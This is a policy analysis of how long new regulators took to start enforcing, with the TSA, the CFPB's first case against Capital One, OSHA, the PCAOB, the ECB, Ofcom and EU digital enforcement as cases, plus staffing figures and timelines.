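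The TSA also misjudged how many people each airport needed. Its headquarters set the first staffing levels without actively consulting the local security directors, and officials later admitted that this had left the workforce unbalanced. According to GAO's *Airport Passenger Screening* (2003), the TSA had 55,600 screeners on 31 March 2003. Mainly for budget reasons, it was due to cut this to the equivalent of 49,600 full-time staff by the end of September, and it expected to reach 45,000 a year later. Planned staffing rose from 30,000 to 60,000 and then fell to 45,000, so no single date usefully marks when the TSA became fully staffed.

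### Were the new screeners any good?

The new screeners had more initial training than the old ones, who had needed only 12 hours in a classroom and 40 on the job. But by September 2003 the TSA had not fully developed refresher courses or training for supervisors. Ten of the 12 airport security directors GAO interviewed had introduced their own refresher courses. Refresher training probably mattered, because the TSA's undercover testers found that screeners did better at airports with frequent training. The agency was also only beginning to restore a system that projects images of weapons onto X-ray screens and records whether screeners notice them. The system had been off since the September 2001 attacks.

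It is hard to say whether the new workforce caught more weapons. In tests reported in July 2002, screeners at 32 large airports missed fake guns, dynamite or bombs almost a quarter of the time, but contractors were then still doing the screening at most airports. Later tests found weaknesses among federal screeners too. The TSA had made these tests harder than the old ones, so a high failure rate does not prove that screening had got worse.

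In 2004 the inspector general said that federal and private screeners performed "equally poorly", according to Shackelford's *tsa inspector general reports that airport screeners perform poorly*, a summary of an Associated Press report. The private screeners presumably worked at the five airports where the TSA was trying out contractors. These contractors initially had to follow all the TSA's procedures, so the comparison is weak evidence about the workforce that the TSA replaced. There is better evidence that the new screeners left less often. Turnover in the first months was 10%, compared with an annual average of 105% under the previous contractors, although few people had yet had time to leave.

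### When did the TSA start to regulate?

The TSA began regulating much as the EPA and the NRC had, by taking over another agency's work. On 17 February 2002, 90 days after Bush signed the law, it assumed the aviation security functions of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), as announced in TSA's *Assumption of Civil Aviation Security Functions and Responsibilities* (2002). That date is the best candidate for the agency's opening. The FAA's security staff, rules and open cases moved to the TSA too, and by mid-July more than 1,000 of the TSA's 4,000 or so employees had come from the FAA. The TSA soon reissued the FAA's security directives on airport perimeters and access. Like the NRC's bulletin on cracked pipes, these applied to facilities generally.

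The TSA's procedures for fines took longer to put in place. The FAA's procedures referred to the FAA's own lawyers and decision-maker, so the TSA had to adapt them before its staff could fill those roles. The TSA's version, copied largely from the FAA's, took effect on 8 August 2002 (Federal Register, 2002), nearly nine months after the TSA was founded.

The date of the first fine is less certain. A *USA Today* article, apparently from early 2004, reported that the TSA had "quietly" begun fining passengers a year earlier. A forum user, HSVTSO Dean (2011), reposted it in *Empty magazines and the checkpoint*. This would put the first fines on passengers in early 2003, a little over a year after the law, though the TSA may have penalised an airline or airport sooner. The TSA fined one Los Angeles lawyer $150 for a steak knife that she said she had forgotten was in her briefcase, and raised the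 fine to $300 when she didn't pay. Such cases needed little investigation because a screener had already found the prohibited item.

The deadline for putting screeners in 429 airports drew TSA inspectors away from the rest of airport security. The TSA completed relatively few full airport inspections in the 2002 financial year because its inspectors were mainly watching the screening operation, according to GAO's *Aviation Security*, a 2004 report on airport perimeters and staff access. The following year, the TSA had authority to use 639 full-time staff for airport inspections but assigned only 358.

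Between October 2003 and February 2004 the TSA took 867 enforcement actions against airport operators. It settled 571 with counselling and sent warning notices or letters of correction in 229. Staff recommended a fine in the other 67, but the TSA did not confirm how many it imposed. Officials argued that cooperation improved security more than penalties did. They may have been right, but the 2001 act required the TSA to assess whether its penalties worked, and it had not done so.

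*Airport Policy News*, published by the Reason Foundation, an American think tank, put part of the blame on Congress for dividing responsibility for airport security. The TSA ran the screening itself but only supervised the airports' control of their perimeters and secure areas. The record partly supports this complaint, because the TSA put its own screening first when it was short of staff.

### Could a specialist regulator do the same?

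A regulator that needs a few hundred scarce specialists would also benefit from some of the TSA's methods, such as an exemption from ordinary hiring rules and the use of borrowed, experienced managers. It could also spend more on each recruit because it would hire so few. Even at ten times the TSA's cost per recruit, finding 300 specialists would cost about $30 million, although their salaries would be a separate and continuing problem.

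The TSA advertised a job that millions of adults could learn in a few weeks, and it could reject more than nine in ten applicants and still have more than enough people. Britain's chemicals regulator could not hire toxicologists this way, because they take years to train and other employers want them too. Contractors could teach screening from 400 identical training kits, but no such kit exists for teaching people to judge whether a company's safety evidence is sound.

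The TSA's air marshals, armed officers who travel on passenger flights, are a somewhat closer comparison because they needed more specialised training. GAO reported in 2004 that the government had shortened their course to expand the service quickly. It planned to teach additional skills in an advanced course later, but funding cuts delayed this for some marshals. A specialist regulator expanding quickly would also be tempted to lower its standards, and would have far fewer candidates to choose from.

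## Why did the CFPB wait two years to bring its first case?

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) oversees mortgages, credit cards and other financial products sold to households. It needed lawyers, economists and bank examiners, so it is a better guide than the TSA to how long a specialist regulator takes to start. President Obama signed its founding law, the Dodd-Frank Act, on 21 July 2010. The bureau announced its first public enforcement action, against the credit card lender Capital One, on 18 July 2012, nearly two years later.

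The bureau spent the first of those years preparing, because it could not yet use most of its powers. It then went five and a half months without a director, and it could not use some of its powers without one. The Capital One investigation probably began during that gap and continued for months after it.

### Inherited powers and new ones

Before 2010, seven federal agencies shared the work of protecting borrowers and savers. In *The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau*, Kennedy, McCoy and Bernstein (2012) argue that none of the banking regulators treated this work as central, because their main job was keeping banks sound. All three had held senior posts at the bureau, so they were not neutral.

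Dodd-Frank moved many of the seven agencies' powers to the CFPB. The bureau would write the rules under 18 existing laws, including the Truth in Lending Act, which requires lenders to disclose what credit costs. It would also check whether the about one hundred banks with more than $10 billion in assets obeyed those laws, and take action if they didn't.

Congress also gave the bureau a new power to supervise payday lenders, mortgage brokers and other nonbank financial companies, which no federal agency had supervised before. Another new power let the bureau act against unfair, deceptive or abusive practices across most of consumer finance.

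Most of these powers would start on a single transfer date, which the Treasury secretary had to choose. The law allowed any date between 180 days and 12 months after the signing, or up to 18 months with an extension. Timothy Geithner chose 21 July 2011, the latest date allowed without an extension. His notice, CFPB's *Designated Transfer Date* (2010), explained that the bureau needed time to hire people, combine bank examiners from five agencies and build a programme for supervising non-banks. CFPB's *September 2010*, a later post about the decision, nonetheless called the deadline "ambitious".

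### A year of preparation

The Treasury started work before the law passed, commissioning a study in May 2010 of how earlier federal agencies had started up or merged. In September Obama chose Elizabeth Warren, a Harvard law professor who had helped to propose such an agency, to lead the preparations. The team had 100 members by December, less than five months after Obama signed the law, according to CFPB's *December 2010*. The bureau had no employees of its own until it launched a temporary personnel system in February 2011, according to CFPB's *February 2011*. Until then, the team's members were Treasury employees or on loan from other agencies.

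The CFPB's planners tried to learn from other agencies' mistakes. Thorson and Coleman (2011), the inspectors general of the Treasury and the Federal Reserve, told Congress that a recently created agency had used six different pay systems for people doing the same job, which damaged morale. The CFPB therefore planned to have a single pay system in place before the transferred staff arrived, with salaries comparable to those at other financial regulators.

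The bureau borrowed much of the rest. It used the Treasury's email and one of the Treasury's offices for its accounts. Dodd-Frank was abolishing the Office of Thrift Supervision, one of the seven agencies, and the bureau planned to move into that agency's headquarters and use its computer system to store records on the banks the bureau supervised. Raj Date, one of the bureau's early leaders, described the job as "in roughly equal measures a startup and a post-merger integration".

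Money was less of a problem for the bureau than for many new agencies, because it did not have to wait for Congress to pass a budget. The Congressional Research Service's *Introduction to Financial Services* (2025) explains that the Federal Reserve, which has its own income, must provide the amount the bureau's director requests, up to a legal cap. During the first year, the Treasury secretary made the requests. The team asked for $18.4 million on 11 August 2010, three weeks after the law was signed, and by the following June its requests totaled more than $135 million.

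### How ready was it in July 2011?

The Treasury and Federal Reserve Offices of Inspector General published their *Review of CFPB Implementation Planning Activities* (2011) six days before the transfer date. They thought the bureau's plans were appropriate, but warned that success would depend partly on carrying them out.

By 30 June the bureau had offered transfers to 349 people at other regulators. So far 172 had accepted, about a seventh of the more than 1,200 employees it wanted by the end of 2012, and some had yet to reply. The EPA and the NRC had opened with thousands of transferred staff, but the CFPB would have to recruit most of its people itself.

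The bureau had filled four of its six most senior posts below the director, and 19 of the 35 posts at the next level. One of the two vacant senior posts was head of supervision, fair lending and enforcement, the division that would examine companies and bring cases. But the four managers who would report to that person were in place, including the head of enforcement, Richard Cordray.

Other parts of the bureau were close to ready. The examiners' handbook was nearly finished, and new examiners had begun a four-week training course. The complaints centre would open on the transfer date but at first handle only credit card complaints, referring people with other complaints to the existing regulators.

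The bureau had more than 750 employees by the end of 2011, according to Kennedy and colleagues. It is unclear when it passed 1,200. *The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau*, Fischer and Rodriguez's 2013 report for the Bipartisan Policy Center, a Washington think tank, lists 1,073 hires over 17 months but does not specify which months. If the count starts at the transfer date, the bureau probably missed its target for the end of 2012 by a modest margin.

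### Powers that depended on a director

Dodd-Frank put the bureau under a single director, nominated by the president and confirmed by the Senate. Until a director was confirmed, section 1066(a) let the Treasury secretary perform the bureau's functions "under this subtitle". That subtitle covered the transfers from the seven agencies, but most of the new powers were elsewhere in the Act.

*Limitations on the Secretary of the Treasury's Authority to Exercise the Powers*, a May 2011 legal analysis by the Congressional Research Service, concluded that the secretary could probably use the inherited powers but not the new ones. It added that the point was open to debate and that companies might sue.

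From 21 July 2011, the bureau could examine a large bank and enforce the older consumer laws against it. It generally could not use the new ban on unfair, deceptive or abusive practices, or send examiners to a payday lender. One inherited law, though, already allowed rules against unfair or deceptive mortgage practices, so the Treasury secretary could probably have written such rules for mortgages but not for student loans.

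Obama probably could not get around the problem by naming an acting director. The law on temporary appointments appeared to cover only jobs that someone had left, and nobody had ever held this one.

Republicans in Congress wanted a five-member commission to run the bureau instead of a single director, and wanted Congress to control its budget. Forty-four Republican senators, enough to block a vote, refused to confirm a director until the structure changed. Their worry about giving one person so much control became relevant to the bureau's supporters too in February 2025, when an acting director put most of its work on hold (Bloomberg Government, *Bessent Empowered to Freeze CFPB Under Agency's Founding Law*, 2025).

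Both the Senate and Obama contributed to the vacancy. Obama did not nominate Cordray until 18 July 2011, almost a year after signing the law and three days before the transfer date. Even a friendly Senate would have struggled to confirm him by then.

On 4 January 2012 Obama appointed Cordray without a Senate vote, using the president's power to fill vacancies while the Senate is in recess. The bureau started supervising non-banks the next day. In its announcement, the CFPB described this as one of the main new responsibilities it had "acquired with a director". PHH, a mortgage company, later told investors that the bureau had begun investigating it on 11 January.

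The appointment was legally doubtful from the start. Foley & Lardner's client note, *New CFPB Director's First Act*, explained that Republicans questioned whether the Senate was in recess at all, because it had been holding brief formal sessions. Spencer Bachus, who chaired the House Financial Services Committee, argued that even a valid recess appointment would not bring the new powers into effect, because section 1066 required a director confirmed by the Senate (Hamilton, 2012, *House Oversight Chair Asks DOJ for Information About Cordray Recess Appointment*). Congress's researchers had concluded the year before that a recess appointee would probably have all of those powers.

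### Capital One

The bureau's first public case came from a routine examination of a large bank, Capital One. The bank sold its card customers extra products, such as credit monitoring and "payment protection", which could cancel some payments if a customer lost a job or became disabled. When people with low credit scores or credit limits phoned to activate a new card, call centres working for the bank tried to sell them these products.

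CFPB examiners found that call centre staff had told some callers the products were free or compulsory. They also sold payment protection to unemployed people who could not claim many of its benefits, and enrolled some customers without their consent. The CFPB ordered the bank to refund about $140 million to two million customers and pay a $25 million penalty.

The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which regulates national banks, acted against Capital One on the same day. It imposed a separate $35 million penalty and ordered $150 million in refunds, which included the CFPB's $140 million (OCC, 2012). Refunds and penalties from the two agencies totaled $210 million, the figure in American Banker's *CFPB Puts Industry on Notice with First Enforcement Action*.

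The CFPB's *Stipulation and Consent Order* (2012) relied on the new ban on deceptive practices, so the bureau probably could not have issued it before Cordray's appointment. The OCC could have acted without him because it used an older law against unfair and deceptive practices that the CFPB had not inherited.

Capital One neither admitted nor denied the findings, but it agreed to the order and accepted the bureau's jurisdiction. This spared the bureau a court fight over whether Cordray held his job lawfully. The OCC's involvement also helped, because customers would still have been owed refunds if a court had thrown out the CFPB's order.

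The bureau used the case to warn other institutions, sending them a bulletin about similar sales tactics. Amy Friend, a consultant quoted by American Banker, thought other banks should heed the warning. But she noted that the case did not show how the bureau would define "abusive" practices, the most novel part of its power.

### The doubt over Cordray's early decisions

The Senate confirmed Cordray in July 2013, and Obama appointed him again on 17 July. Six weeks later, Cordray used the CFPB's *Notice of Ratification* (2013) to approve everything he had done as a recess appointee. He wrote that he believed those actions were lawful but wanted to avoid "any possible uncertainty".

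The caution was sensible. In 2014 the Supreme Court ruled, in *NLRB v. Noel Canning*, that Obama had lacked the power to make three other recess appointments, which he made on the same day as Cordray's. The CFPB (2020) acknowledged that Cordray's first appointment had not been constitutionally proper either, and ratified many of its past actions again. The recess appointment let the bureau start using its new powers 18 months before the Senate confirmed a director, but the bureau had to defend the legality of its early actions for years.

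### What caused the delay?

A lack of staff best explains the first year of the delay. The law did not allow powers to transfer to the bureau in the first 180 days, and Geithner set the transfer date about six months after that. In January 2011, the earliest the transfer could have happened, the bureau had little more than 100 people and no personnel system of its own. With an earlier date, it would have had to examine large banks before it had a team to do the work. Even with a director, the bureau could not have brought the Capital One case in that first year, because the ban on deceptive practices took effect only on the transfer date.

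The lack of a director explains only part of the next 167 days. It clearly delayed the supervision of non-banks, since the bureau launched that programme one day after Cordray's appointment and had evidently prepared it in advance. The delay was even longer if counted from when Obama signed the law, because the power to supervise non-banks took effect then, but in 2010 the bureau had hardly any examiners.

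For Capital One, the vacancy probably mattered less. The order covers sales calls up to 9 January 2012 and counts customers up to 17 January, so the bureau must have been gathering facts after Cordray took office. It might have finished somewhat sooner with a director in place from July 2011, but probably not five months sooner. The bureau could also have brought a case under one of the inherited laws that autumn, but it announced none. Its lawyers may have feared a challenge to the Treasury secretary's authority, or they may not have had a case ready.

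The investigation took less than a year if it began after the transfer date. Before that date, the bureau could have joined another regulator's examination, but only with permission. Capital One set aside $75 million for the matter in the first quarter of 2012, so it already expected to pay by then, at least three months before the announcement. The bureau presumably spent those last months agreeing on terms and coordinating with the OCC. This was not slow for a new agency. The EPA took 18 months to reach its final decision on DDT, even though it had inherited the staff and the dispute.

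The bank may also have changed its behaviour well before the order. According to a separate OCC (2012) document, the faulty sales practices ended on 17 December 2011, more than two weeks before Cordray's appointment. The examiners may have persuaded Capital One to stop while the bureau still had only its inherited powers, but the bank could have had other reasons.

### The bureau's early reputation

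Fischer and Rodriguez's task force spent almost a year reviewing the bureau, interviewing banks, consumer groups, other regulators and CFPB staff. Its report, published in September 2013, was broadly favourable. The bureau had done well at meeting Congress's deadlines for new rules, while the Securities and Exchange Commission, founded in the 1930s, had missed about half its deadlines under the same Act.

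The CFPB met several of those deadlines with only days to spare. It issued its rule on sending money abroad in January 2012 and its first rule on which larger non-banks it would supervise that July, each one day early. In January 2013 it finished a major rule on whether borrowers could afford their mortgages, 11 days early. The Federal Reserve had drafted that rule and received about 18,000 comments on it, which the CFPB then had to consider.

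Fischer and Rodriguez found that the bureau's oversight of non-banks was still limited in 2013, largely because the required rules had taken so much of its time. The bureau had gained the legal power to supervise these companies 20 months earlier, when it got a director, but its examiners and managers still had to find time to use it.

The task force also wanted the bureau to finish examinations more promptly. It objected to enforcement lawyers taking part in them, because this discouraged banks from speaking frankly. The bureau tended to make better decisions when it consulted widely than when it worked in private. Fischer and Rodriguez thought it was too early to draw firm conclusions about the bureau's performance.

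In late 2010, some Republicans worried that Warren had never managed or created an organisation of this size, according to the Center for Public Integrity. In the House Oversight Committee's *Issa, Bachus Call on White House to Disclose Details*, Bachus and another senior Republican, Darrell Issa, also complained that Obama had avoided a Senate vote by making her an adviser. The first year's planning answered much of the concern about management. The courts' later view of recess appointments showed that the objection to avoiding the Senate was stronger.

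### The four dates

| | CFPB | Days after founding |
|---|---|---|
| Founding date | 21 July 2010 | 0 |
| Opening date | 21 July 2011 | 365 |
| First compulsory act | 18 July 2012 (Capital One order, the first public case) | 728 |
| Planned staffing | Unclear; more than 750 staff at the end of 2011, against a target of more than 1,200 by the end of 2012 | Unclear |

The date given for the bureau's first compulsory act is probably too late. The bureau began supervising banks in July 2011. Bank examinations are confidential, but a bank cannot simply refuse one, so the bureau was probably making binding demands for information within months of opening, about a year before its first public case.

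## How long have other new regulators taken?

The EPA, the NRC, the TSA and the CFPB are a poor sample of new regulators. People still write about them because they became important or began dramatically, and a regulator that spent its early years waiting for a law would attract less attention. Two of the four inherited nearly all their staff and powers. All four are American, and the newest dates from 2010.

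Eight more regulators give a wider picture. One is OSHA, the American workplace safety agency that issued its first citation a month after opening. The others are:

- The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which polices the firms that audit American listed companies.
- The banking supervision arm of the European Central Bank (ECB), which oversees the euro area's largest banks.
- The California Privacy Protection Agency, which enforces the state's consumer privacy law.
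- Ofcom's online safety operation, which makes websites and apps in Britain deal with illegal and harmful content.
- The Digital Markets Unit, a part of Britain's Competition and Markets Authority that deals with the market power of the largest technology companies.
- The European Commission team that enforces the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms and search engines.
- The EU's Anti-Money Laundering Authority (AMLA), which will supervise some of the riskiest financial firms.

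The table below measures time from the day each law was signed or adopted or, in California, the day voters approved it. This makes the two British bodies look faster, because the government had picked both for the work years before Parliament passed the laws.

| Regulator | Founding date | Opening date | First compulsory act | Months from founding to first act | Staffing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
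| OSHA | 29 December 1970 | 28 April 1971 | 28 May 1971 (citation) | 5 | 1,100 posts authorised for its first full financial year |
| PCAOB | 30 July 2002 | 6 January 2003 | 24 May 2005 (first disciplinary order) | 34 | Eight people at opening, about 300 two years later |
| ECB banking supervision | 15 October 2013 | 4 November 2014 | February 2015 (liquidity requirements for one bank) | 16 | About 85% of 1,073 posts filled by the end of 2014, 96% a year later |
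| California Privacy Protection Agency | 3 November 2020 | 14 June 2021 (first board meeting) | November 2024 (fines on two data brokers) | 48 | First executive director appointed 11 months after the vote |
| Ofcom, online safety | 26 October 2023 | Already open | 14 April 2025 (information notice to 4chan) | 18 | 346 recruited by March 2023, about 450 planned |
| Digital Markets Unit | 24 May 2024 | 7 April 2021 | 14 January 2025 (investigation of Google) | 8 | Part of a larger authority |
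| Digital Services Act team | 19 October 2022 | 25 August 2023 (first duties apply) | 12 October 2023 (request for information to X) | 12 | Part of a Commission department |
| AMLA | 31 May 2024 | 1 July 2025 | Direct supervision starts in 2028 | About 43, if on schedule | More than 400 planned |

The median time from founding to first compulsory act is about 17 months, with a range of five months to four years. AMLA's figure uses a scheduled date, but the median would be the same if AMLA acted a year early.

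The median for the four famous agencies is nine or ten months, if the TSA's first fine dates from early 2003. The median for all 12 is about 15 months. The famous agencies look faster, but with so few cases the difference could be due to chance.

The choice of starting point matters more. Measuring the two British bodies from the government's decisions in 2020 raises the median for the eight to more than three years.

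The regulators' first acts also differ in difficulty. A request for information takes far less work than a fine, and the PCAOB began inspecting audit firms more than a year before it disciplined one. Ofcom, the Digital Services Act team, the ECB and the California agency issued their first fines between two and four years after their founding laws.

### OSHA's fast start

OSHA followed its first citation with thousands of inspections. By the end of 1971, inspectors had visited 14,452 workplaces, alleged 35,839 violations and proposed $737,486 in penalties, according to the U.S. Department of Labor's *The President's Report on Occupational Safety and Health* (1972). The proposed penalties averaged about $20 per violation, which may be why employers contested just 358 of the citations.

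OSHA started with existing resources. The Labor Department already had a Bureau of Labor Standards with a $6.1 million budget, and the bureau's director, George Guenther, became OSHA's first head. As soon as Nixon signed the law, the department asked Congress for more money, and it received another $9.1 million for the rest of that financial year. OSHA soon had 10 regional offices, 49 area offices and two offices for the docks.

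It could also use existing federal standards and industry associations' voluntary "consensus standards" as its rules. Employers had 90 days to get used to them.

By the end of 1971 OSHA had trained only 344 inspectors, 68 of whom worked for state governments, while the law covered about five million workplaces. At that year's pace of inspections, visiting every workplace once would have taken more than two centuries. OSHA therefore concentrated on deaths and serious accidents, workers' complaints, five dangerous industries and five dangerous substances, including asbestos and lead.

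OSHA had also expected most states to run their own programmes, so it limited how many inspectors it hired. Fewer states took part than it had hoped. The U.S. Department of Labor's history *George Guenther Administration, 1971-1973* concludes that this left the agency poorly prepared to enforce the law nationwide.

The borrowed rules caused longer-lasting trouble. The law required OSHA to adopt the consensus standards but allowed two years to phase them in. OSHA adopted them word for word, all at once, and they took effect in August 1971. Inspectors now had to enforce fussy rules that do little harm as voluntary advice. One rule, which OSHA (2009) itself calls "much ridiculed", required split toilet seats. According to the official history, the episode gave the agency a lasting reputation as a "nit picker".

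Small businesses complained to Congress, where members introduced more than 80 bills in 1972 to limit OSHA's powers. Congress twice passed spending bills that included an exemption for small employers. Nixon vetoed both over a budget dispute, so OSHA kept its authority over small firms largely by luck.

In 1976 GAO still listed as unresolved whether the thousands of existing standards were necessary and adequate to prevent injuries. In 1977, six years after adopting the rules in a month, OSHA began reviewing more than 1,000 consensus standards. It ended up changing more than 900 safety rules.

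### Borrowed examiners at the European Central Bank

The ECB had about a year to become a bank supervisor. The 2008 financial crisis had forced European governments to rescue banks. The rescues pushed up public debt, which weakened the banks again. EU leaders tried to break this cycle by moving supervision of the euro area's largest banks from national authorities to the ECB, which already ran monetary policy.

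The regulation dates from October 2013. The European Court of Auditors' *Single Supervisory Mechanism* (2016) found that the ECB had set up the new system on schedule by November 2014. The ECB's 113 calls for staff attracted 25,000 applicants. The auditors compared a sample of CVs with the job requirements and found that the people hired had the right skills. But the ECB did not start checking references systematically until December 2015, which was a similar but less serious lapse than the TSA's shortcut on background checks.

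In March 2016 the joint teams that supervised the largest banks had the equivalent of 846 full-time staff from national authorities and 455 from the ECB. Relying on national staff let the ECB supervise some 120 banking groups from its first day, but it had little control over whom the national authorities sent. Inspection teams usually included very few ECB employees, and a supervisor from the bank's home or host country led most of them. This reliance was an awkward compromise, because the reform was meant to loosen ties between banks and their national governments.

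The auditors also saw signs that the ECB had too few staff. It had based its staffing plans on how many people national authorities used for similar work, without a detailed analysis of what the new system would need. The auditors could say less about the quality of supervision because the ECB refused to show them inspection reports or the supervisory board's decisions.

National authorities told the ECB about roughly 220 applications, such as requests for banking licences, that they did not expect to finish processing before the handover. The ECB took over only one and left the rest to the authorities that had started them, according to its first annual report on supervision (ECB 2015).

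Before opening, the ECB had also issued 120 decisions on which banks were important enough for it to supervise directly, and three banks challenged theirs. The table leaves these decisions out because they settled who would supervise a bank, not what the bank had to do. The earliest published example of a demand on a named bank is from February 2015, three months after opening, when the ECB set liquidity requirements for Permanent TSB in Ireland. Liquidity means cash, or assets a bank can quickly turn into cash.

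Permanent TSB fell short of those requirements later that year, and of a second set in early 2016. ECB (2017) announced a €2.5 million penalty in August 2017, after the bank had fixed the problem. BBC News' *Irish bank PTSB fined £2.3m by ECB for liquidity breaches* described it as the first such penalty since the ECB took over supervision. The penalty came almost four years after the regulation, although the ECB had been giving banks binding instructions for most of that time.

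The same reform created the Single Resolution Board, an EU agency that plans for bank failures and winds banks up if necessary. The board had to start from scratch. According to Eunews, the European Court of Auditors found that it struggled from the beginning to recruit enough people with the right skills, and that the delays harmed all areas of its work. The two bodies recruited from similar professions to deal with the same crisis, so the comparison suggests the ECB gained a lot from having an established institution and national supervisors behind it.

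### Building an audit regulator from eight people

The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), a specialist regulator, grew quickly without a ready-made workforce. Congress created it in July 2002, after accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom. It opened less than six months later with four board members and four staff, according to the SEC Historical Society's *Auditing the Auditors*.

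Before it opened, the board decided to inspect the four largest audit firms by the end of its first year to show that it was serious. George Diacont, who had a few months to hire inspectors and design the programme, compared this to building a plane while flying it. He kept these first inspections limited. The staff came from the US Securities and Exchange Commission and from every large accounting firm. Phil Wedemeyer, a consultant on the inspections, recalled that they had no shared culture at first.

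The PCAOB also needed a working registration system by 22 October 2003, because from that date an American firm could not audit a listed company unless it had registered with the board. *The First 500 Days*, a speech by a PCAOB board member, describes registration as the basis of the board's authority over the profession. Firms that registered had to accept inspections.

By the end of 2004 the PCAOB had 1,389 registered firms and about 300 staff. It planned to add 150 people in 2005 and to increase its inspectors from 130 to 220, with a budget of $152.8 million, according to Accounting Today's *PCAOB passes expansionary budget*. It issued its first disciplinary order in May 2005, revoking the registration of a small New York firm. If the table counted the 2003 inspections as the first compulsory act, the PCAOB's delay would fall from 34 months to 17 or less, but the median for the eight regulators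 would barely change.

The PCAOB could examine its most powerful firms within about 17 months of its founding law, but took twice as long to punish anyone. It had some unusual advantages: its recruits already knew how to audit, and the firms it regulated could not legally work without its permission.

### Ofcom's long wait

Ofcom had years to hire staff before it had an online safety law to enforce. The government confirmed in 2020 that Ofcom would regulate online safety, and Ofcom began preparing that year, according to Civil Service World's *New online safety regime will cost £169m, Ofcom says*. Ministers did not introduce the bill until March 2022, and it became law in October 2023.

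By March 2023 Ofcom had recruited 346 people for the work and spent about £56 million. Its staffing target kept changing because Parliament was still amending the bill. The government had widened the scope of the rules, and Ofcom had decided it needed a separate unit to supervise the largest companies. Computer Weekly reported that Ofcom therefore needed another 104 people, for a total of 450 by the end of 2024.

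It is hard to check whether Ofcom reached that total. A minister told Parliament that Ofcom's Online Safety Group had 189 full-time posts in 2023/24 (Parallel Parliament, *Ofcom*, 2025). But that figure left out people who worked on online safety elsewhere in Ofcom, such as its lawyers and researchers.

In *Preparedness for online safety regulation* (2023), the National Audit Office expected the full system to be working in 2025 at the earliest, and put the cost of preparing and introducing it at £169 million by the end of 2024-25. It thought Ofcom had made a good start, but it was judging Ofcom's preparations because there were no online safety cases to examine.

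Before Ofcom could enforce the new law's main duties, it had to consult on and publish codes of practice explaining how companies could comply. The first codes became enforceable in March 2025, 17 months after the bill became law and more than four years after Ofcom started preparing.

After that Ofcom moved quickly. On 14 April 2025 it sent a formal notice to 4chan, a message board known for light moderation, demanding its assessment of the risks from illegal content. This may not have been Ofcom's first notice under the Act, but it led to the first fine. 4chan ignored it and a second notice, so in October Ofcom fined the company £20,000, according to Ofcom's *Investigation into 4chan and its compliance with duties to protect its users* (2025). Ofcom had said when it opened the investigation that fines could reach £18 million, and BetaNews wrote in *UK regulators hit 4chan with paltry fine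 for failure to comply* (2025) that the fine looked meaningless by comparison.

Ignoring a letter is an easy breach to prove, so the number of cases Ofcom could run at once is a better sign of its capacity than the fine. By the time of the fine, it had opened 21 investigations into the providers of 69 sites and apps, according to Ofcom (2025). It did this in about seven months, which would have been difficult if it had started hiring only when the bill became law.

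The law and the codes seem to have delayed Ofcom more than hiring did. But Ofcom had to write the codes itself, so the last 17 months also depended on how fast its staff could work. The 4chan fine came 718 days after the Online Safety Act became law, almost exactly as long as the CFPB took to bring its first public case.

### The Digital Markets Unit

The Digital Markets Unit waited even longer between opening and using its powers. The government announced it in November 2020 and opened it inside the Competition and Markets Authority in April 2021. Until Parliament passed a law, the unit could study digital markets and advise ministers but had no new powers over the companies. The government introduced the bill in April 2023, and it became law in May 2024.

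The powers took effect on 1 January 2025. Two weeks later the authority opened an investigation into whether Google had "strategic market status" in search, a legal label that lets it set special rules for a company. It confirmed the label in October 2025. The table uses the opening of the investigation because the authority could then compel Google to provide information, though it could not set rules for Google's conduct until it had confirmed the label.

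The unit took two weeks, eight months or just over four years to act, depending on the starting date. The two-week figure shows the benefit of having people ready when powers arrive. The four-year figure is more useful for judging how long Google remained free of the new rules.

### The Digital Services Act, from duties to a first fine

The European Commission gave the job of enforcing the Digital Services Act to staff in an existing department, so it did not need a new agency. The department could hire more people while the duties on companies took effect in stages.

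The EU's Digital Services Act became law in October 2022. In April 2023 the European Commission named the first 19 very large platforms and search engines, those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. They had four months to comply with the act's strictest duties, which include assessing and reducing the risks their services create.

The duties began to apply on 25 August 2023. On 12 October, 48 days later, the Commission sent X (formerly Twitter) a formal request for information about illegal content and disinformation after the Hamas attacks on Israel that month. A company can be fined for giving false or incomplete answers to such a request. The Commission opened formal proceedings against X on 18 December, less than four months after the duties began.

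The Commission then slowed down. It published its preliminary findings in July 2024 and did not fine X until 5 December 2025, nearly two years after opening the proceedings. The law entitled X to see the evidence and reply to it, which accounts for some of the time. The €120 million fine covered misleading blue "verified" badges, a poor public archive of advertisements and obstacles for researchers who wanted data. The Commission was still investigating illegal content, the subject of the first request.

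The Commission got one large company to change its product more than a year and a half before it fined anyone. In April 2024 it opened proceedings over TikTok Lite, an app that rewarded users for watching videos, and said it intended to order TikTok to suspend the rewards in the EU. TikTok suspended them two days later, eight months after the duties began, and that August made a binding commitment not to bring them back.

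TikTok Lite was probably an easier case because the rewards were new and available in only two EU countries, so TikTok gave up little, while X was defending central features of its service. The first fine therefore marks when the Commission could finish a contested case, which is much later than when a company might start to take its threats seriously.

### Delays that the law itself sets

Some new regulators wait because their founding laws require it. AMLA, the EU's anti-money-laundering authority, opened in July 2025, 13 months after its founding regulation was adopted, but under that law it will not start supervising financial firms directly until 2028. In the meantime it has to recruit staff, help to write detailed rules and choose which firms to supervise. The 43 months between the regulation and direct supervision were planned, and nobody can yet say whether the authority could have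 been ready sooner.

California's delay was partly planned too. Voters created the privacy agency in November 2020 and gave it until July 2022 to write its first rules. Enforcement of the new law was to begin a year later. The agency had no executive director until October 2021 and did not finish the rules until March 2023. A court postponed their enforcement for a year, but an appeals court reversed that decision in February 2024.

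The agency's first published fines, in November 2024, were against two data brokers, companies that collect and sell personal information. They had failed to register with the state, another breach that was simple to prove. The agency's first fine under the main privacy law was $632,500 against Honda, in March 2025. The agency had missed its deadline for adopting rules by about nine months, but the timetable voters approved accounts for 32 of the 48 months before its first fines.

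### What have other studies measured?

None of the main studies of new regulators gives an average start-up time. Audit bodies usually examine one agency at a time and ask whether it has met its own plan. The National Audit Office asked whether preparations for online safety were far enough along. The European Court of Auditors interviewed ECB staff, reviewed documents, and sent questionnaires to national authorities and banks. In 1976, GAO asked about the quality of OSHA's standards and whether it inspected the most dangerous workplaces first.

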